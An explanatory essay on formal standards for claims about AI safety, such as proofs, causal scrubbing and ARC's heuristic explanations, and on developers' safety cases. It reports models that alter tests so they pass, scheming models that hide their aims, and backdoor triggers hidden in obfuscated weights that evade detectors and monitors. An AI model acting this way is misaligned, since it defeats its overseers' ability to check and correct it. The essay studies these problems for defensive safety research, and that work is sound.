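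A low enough bound on the failure rate is also a guarantee about every input. If a set contains N equally likely inputs, a single failure makes the failure rate 1/N, so a proof that the rate is below 1/N rules out any failure. The four-number network has 16,777,216 inputs, and the cubic proof leaves about 787,000 of them uncertified on average. No proof could certify all of them, since the average network gets about 13,000 wrong. But the cubic proof certifies whole sets of inputs, and it guarantees that the network is right on every input in those sets. A language model has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, so even if a catastrophe had a probability of only 10⁻¹⁸ on a random one, about 10⁴⁵² of them would still cause it.

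Apollo Research's *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024) describes scheming as AI systems hiding their true capabilities and objectives while covertly pursuing misaligned goals. The claim about hidden aims differs in form from the others because there is no f to average. A goal isn't an output, and nobody has a formula for computing a network's goals. A low rate of catastrophe doesn't rule out a hidden aim, because a model could behave perfectly on the stated distribution and pursue the aim only on inputs outside it. In practice, though, a hidden aim that never led to a catastrophic output on any input the model received would do little harm. A rate claim about the inputs a model will actually receive could therefore give much of the assurance that people want from the stronger claim.

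Such a rate claim has five premises. Someone must be able to write catastrophe as a function of the output, the stated distribution must match deployment, and the result must hold on rare inputs. Nothing relevant may be hidden in the weights, and the method must work on a large trained model.

### Writing catastrophe as a function

All three standards take the scoring function f as given, so none of them helps with this premise. ARC suggests building a detector from a team of GPT-5 copies that investigate whether the model has done anything suspicious. The function to explain is then the model together with the detector, which might be the larger of the two. A proof would have to bound both, and an estimator would need an explanation of both.

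Some catastrophes also can't be recognized from the output alone. ARC counts indirect risks, such as a model that sabotages the training of a newer model, which later carries out a coup. The sabotage could be one plausible line of code, and whether it was catastrophic depends on what happens months later. ARC therefore allows f to score states of the world as well as outputs. It also allows f to be too slow to compute in practice, as long as it is mathematically well defined.

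Training a model against an imperfect detector makes the detector's mistakes matter more. Suppose a model produces 1,000 catastrophic outputs per billion, and the detector catches 990 of them. If training removes exactly those 990, the measured rate is zero and the true rate is 10 per billion. Training might also turn some of the 990 into catastrophic outputs that the detector misses. In either case, a proof that the detector never fires would be valid, but a developer who relied on it would underestimate the danger.

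ARC has spent little time lately on what f should reward, and a staff member wrote in 2026 that he considered this the most neglected part of its agenda. He favors an AI that helps users stay safe and learn about the world, and that leaves hard questions to their future selves. But a model can earn the approval of those future selves either by improving the world or by influencing their judgment of it, and an f based on approval would score both the same.

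### Matching the inputs in deployment

A claim about a rate applies to a stated input distribution, but it can also limit the rate in deployment. If no input is more than k times as likely in deployment as in the stated distribution, the deployment rate is at most k times the stated rate. With k = 50, a rate of one in a billion becomes at most one in 20 million. This works for both proved bounds and estimates, though an estimate remains open to revision. It fails if deployment includes inputs that the stated distribution leaves out, because no finite k covers them.

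Causal scrubbing has the most trouble here because its score describes the dataset and the swaps available within it. Compact proofs do better because researchers can reweight the groups of inputs, but this has worked only where they could list every possible input.

For real text, someone has to measure what users send, because analyzing a network can't show how many people ask for help with homework. ARC is willing to rely on samples here, though it mentions data poisoning as an exception. A deployed model also receives inputs from people trying to make it misbehave. If it acts as an agent, its earlier actions affect what it reads later, so its input distribution depends partly on the model itself.

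ARC's training scheme partly addresses this by searching for the distribution on which the detector fires most often. If a rate claim held for every distribution over a set, it would be a claim about every input in the set, because one of those distributions puts all its weight on the worst input. A search can only approximate covering every distribution, and if it never finds the dangerous inputs, the model trains against the wrong distribution.

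### Rare inputs

If n random inputs produce no catastrophe, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate of catastrophe is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion would therefore take about three billion random inputs without a catastrophe. Causal scrubbing also relies on samples, so it can't show this with fewer.

A proof covers rare inputs as well as common ones, but current bounds are far too loose to show that a network errs on only one input in a billion. The cubic proof, for example, shows only that the average error rate of the four-number networks is at most 4.7%.

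Heuristic explanations have the best evidence for this premise, though mainly from random networks. On small trained language models, searching for inputs that trigger the rare output worked better. ARC notes that such a search can still fail in theory, most importantly when someone has hidden the trigger on purpose.

### Structure hidden in the weights

The argument that weights can hide what a network does comes from cryptography. An obfuscator rewrites a program into one that computes the same function but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a precise version of this idea. It requires that, for any two programs of the same size that compute the same function, no efficient observer who sees an obfuscated version of one can tell which program it came from.

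ARC reports that most cryptographers believe a program's code can be scrambled to hide how it works. It describes the result as code from which an observer can learn only how the program responds to inputs. The formal guarantee is slightly weaker, since scrambled code may reveal anything that every program of the same size computing the same function would reveal. The difference doesn't help someone looking for a hidden trigger.

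A harmless program and a copy of it that is catastrophic on one secret input don't compute quite the same function, so the definition doesn't cover them directly. But cryptographers have proved that the guarantee extends to programs that differ on only a few inputs, if no efficient search can find those inputs. After scrambling, no efficient observer can tell the two programs apart. A large enough neural network can carry out any program, so in principle someone could hide a trigger in a network's weights in the same way.

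ARC's *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* studies this case as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker changes a function so that it misbehaves on a randomly chosen trigger and works as before almost everywhere else. The defender gets the altered function and an input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. If indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defender can succeed against circuits in general. ARC uses such backdoors as an analogy for a deceptive model, which behaves well until it recognizes an opportunity to misbehave.

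Each standard fails differently on scrambled weights. Causal scrubbing would give the harmless program and the dangerous one the same score on any dataset without the trigger. An efficient estimator that saw only the weights would return nearly the same figure for both, so it couldn't be used to identify the dangerous one. A valid proof could never certify the dangerous program as safe, but no efficient search could find a proof that the harmless program has no trigger, because that search would tell the two programs apart, which is impossible by assumption.

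If the trigger appeared in one input in 1,000, a few thousand samples would probably include it, and it would no longer be hidden. The argument therefore casts doubt on claims about rates too small to measure by sampling, and on claims about deployments where an attacker can supply the trigger. It shows that no method that reads only finished weights can work on every network, but it does not show that ordinary training scrambles a network's weights like this.

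Knowing how the network was produced avoids this problem. Someone who watched the scrambling could prove the scrambled program safe by presenting the original program, a proof that the original is harmless, and a record of the scrambling steps. ARC's plan to record structure as training adds it to the weights follows the same idea.

ARC expects this to help with facts that the model has learned but people don't know. In its example, a model learns that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but destroy the ozone layer. If the model plans to recommend them, someone who knows only about refrigerators will approve the plan. But if the fact was added to the explanation when the model learned it, the estimated risk of catastrophe will take it into account. ARC thinks extracting all such facts from a finished model would be infeasible, but collecting them during training is probably possible.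 The ARC researcher says it is "very loosely correct" to describe this as training a second model that is honest by construction.

ARC's plan requires someone to run the explaining algorithm from the start of training. A company that builds on another developer's finished model has no record of that model's training, and neither does an auditor who receives only the weights. ARC also can't yet say what form the record should take, so the plan is still a research direction, though the argument for it is good.

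### Large trained models

No standard supplies the last premise, since none has given a convincing result on a large trained model. If someone computes a proof for a frontier model and the bound is 0%, they have wasted compute but not misled anyone. An estimate for the same model, however, would look plausible even if the explanation missed almost everything, so people need evidence from other trained networks before they can trust it.

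### Good behavior for the wrong reason

A developer may want to know whether a model produced a good output in the intended way. Suppose the model writes code that has to pass some tests. Usually the tests pass because the code works, but once they pass because the model altered them. If f records only whether the tests passed, both outputs score 1, so the developer can't use a claim about the average of f to tell them apart.

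Mechanistic anomaly detection is ARC's proposed solution. A developer would first find an explanation of why the model scores well on a trusted set of inputs. When the model scores well on a new input, the detector would check whether the same explanation accounts for that score. In the example, the explanation for the trusted cases would include the fact that the code works. That fact is missing when the model alters the tests, so the explanation would not account for the good score, and the detector would flag it.

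ARC originally intended heuristic explanations for two uses. The first was detecting when a deployed model behaves for a different reason than it did in training. The second was eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows about a situation even when the situation looks fine to people. ARC explored several other approaches to eliciting latent knowledge and has stopped pursuing most of them.

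Causal scrubbing could support a crude check for whether a model is behaving for a new reason on a new input. A researcher would take a hypothesis that passed on the trusted inputs, run the model on the new input with the swaps the hypothesis permits, and see whether the output changes. But the swaps require other inputs that match the new one on every quantity in the hypothesis, and the most suspicious inputs are the least likely to have such matches. The check would also flag harmless behavior, such as a model solving an unfamiliar problem by a legitimate new method.

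In 2026 a researcher at ARC wrote that the idea was still not "a mathematically well-defined conjecture". Work on it is mostly on hold. He said he couldn't begin to explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could spell it out, although many of his colleagues remained optimistic. He also wrote that, if it worked, it would cure both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward in an unintended way. Without it, none of the three standards could support the claim that a model has no hidden aim, except through the rate of catastrophic outputs.

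### ARC's training pipeline

ARC's plan for a powerful model is to estimate its rate of catastrophe and then train the model to lower that estimate. ARC sets out the steps:

1. Watch the training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert the structure into an explanation that an estimator can use.
3. Combine the estimator with a description of the inputs the model will receive.
4. Estimate a quantity such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.
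5. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably small.

The appeal is that the developer could train against failures that had never occurred in testing.

The steps are at very different stages. The second is a particular obstacle because ARC doesn't yet know how to express structure in general. ARC had no idea how to approach real input distributions until a few months before the post. By the time of the post, it had specific technical questions about them but hadn't yet worked on those questions. ARC has given even less attention to choosing what to train toward, and the researcher doesn't expect it to be able to test its ideas on this for years.

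The final step is a harder test of the estimator than any so far. When ARC estimates the accuracy of a fixed network, the network wasn't chosen to make the estimate wrong. In the final step, training changes the network to lower the estimate, and one way to do that is to find a case where the estimator is mistaken. ARC therefore wants the estimator to be adversarially robust, and hopes that its ban on generalizing from seen cases will achieve this. ARC would also have to keep updating the explanation during this training.

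In 2022, Redwood Research similarly hoped that explanations no person understands might still be useful for safety. Causal scrubbing is an algorithm, so it can test such explanations, and an automated search could propose them. A large explanation that passed could, for example, serve as the account of normal behavior in anomaly detection. The team has since left interpretability research, while ARC still has this hope but uses a different test.

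### The case for guarantees

Other researchers think that an estimate isn't enough for systems that could cause a catastrophe. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) call for AI systems to come with a quantitative guarantee of safety, based on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

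A compact proof is a small example of this. The input distribution is the world model, the function f is the specification, and the program C with its argument Q is the verifier. For a network that finds the largest of four numbers, the world model and specification are trivial and only the verifier is difficult, but all three are hard for an AI system that manages a company's finances.

The program doesn't depend on proofs about large networks, because a verifier could check what a network proposes without explaining the network itself. For example, a network might write a controller for a power grid, along with a proof that the controller keeps the voltage within limits. If the proof is valid, it doesn't matter whether the network is deceptive, because a simple checker rejects anything unproved. This avoids ARC's objection that proofs about a network have to bound its noise. However, the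 approach only works for tasks where people can say precisely what counts as safe.

Critics have mostly attacked the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof concerns symbols, not the physical world, so a guarantee about real behavior is at best a guarantee about an approximation of it. Engineers can approximate a power grid well, but nobody has a good approximation of how a persuasive message affects a million readers or how a new molecule affects the human body. Supporters reply that a world model can allow for a range of possibilities without predicting exactly what will happen. Allowing for a range makes the guarantee more credible, but also harder to obtain, because the proof has to cover the worst possibility in the range. Compact proofs have the same difficulty with noise in the weights.

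The disagreement with ARC is partly about what people should do in the meantime. A guarantee for a narrow tool is possible now but may never extend to a general assistant. ARC's estimates are meant for general systems, but nobody can yet compute an estimate for one. Neither approach gives a developer ready to release a model in 2026 a formal argument that the model is safe.

### What developers rely on in 2026

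Developers have started to describe their safety arguments as safety cases, a term from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

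According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines have three parts:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, clean their training data, and track whether models recognize that they are being tested.
- **Containment.** They should improve the sandboxes that isolate models, and use versions of the model from the training run itself to look for gaps.
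- **Monitoring.** Live monitors should be able to alert a person and pause a run before it leads to harm.

None of these is a formal explanation of the network. OpenAI's recommendation to make tamper-proof records during training is the closest to ARC's plan, but those records contain what the agents did, and ARC needs a record of how the weights changed.

Two months later, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends on security and sandboxing. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors models' written reasoning for signs that they intend to cheat. These measures support a different claim from the four above, that a model couldn't do much damage if it tried. Much of the appeal of this claim is that it doesn't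 require an explanation of the weights.

Anthropic comes closer to claiming that its models have no hidden aim. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, had raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because the company had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

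The reasoning is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which breaks the argument into numbered claims. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims:

| Source of evidence | Judgment of such misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training processes | Somewhat unlikely |
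| The specific processes that trained these models | Somewhat unlikely |
| The alignment assessment of the models | Unlikely |

Each line of evidence is weaker than the conclusion, so the conclusion depends on combining them, which is reasonable if they are at least partly independent. If the same kind of misalignment could escape all four, for example one that appears only when a model is sure nobody is watching, the four together would be little stronger than one. The argument therefore presumes independence, as heuristic explanations do, but informally and about evidence instead of neurons. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes, which could make the lines of evidence fail together.

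The alignment assessment draws on tests of behavior. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the automated behavioral audit the company's most comprehensive alignment test. The audit runs the model through thousands of simulated scenarios, and Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far. If 3,000 such scenarios had produced no catastrophe, the earlier rule would let a developer conclude only that the catastrophe rate is below about one in 1,000 in similar scenarios. Anthropic acknowledges that the testing still has limits. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and studied how much it could speed up AI research, but its summary does not attempt to assess the model's alignment.

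None of the three standards appears in the guidelines that the Indian Express describes or in the claims of Anthropic's argument. Proposals for safety cases about scheming have also relied on evaluations. Apollo Research's 2024 report on the subject, written with researchers from several organizations, including Redwood Research, has the phrase "evaluations-based safety cases" in its full title.

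Some critics think a safety case built this way can't show that a model is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, considers a proposal under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe and stop development if it can't. He objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. He expects auditors to face heavy pressure to let development continue and to fall back on unprincipled judgments, while companies go on taking risks with the auditors' approval.

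A formal standard would give those auditors something definite to check, but how much they could check alone depends on the standard. With a compact proof, they could read the argument Q and run the program C on the weights to get the bound, without trusting the company. With causal scrubbing, they could add their own claims to the company's hypothesis and see whether the score changed, if they had the network and a suitable dataset. Heuristic explanations would be the hardest to audit. ARC doesn't require its estimator to verify an explanation, and a developer could select true arguments that make the risk look small. The auditors would need to watch the explaining algorithm run during training, or repeat the training themselves.
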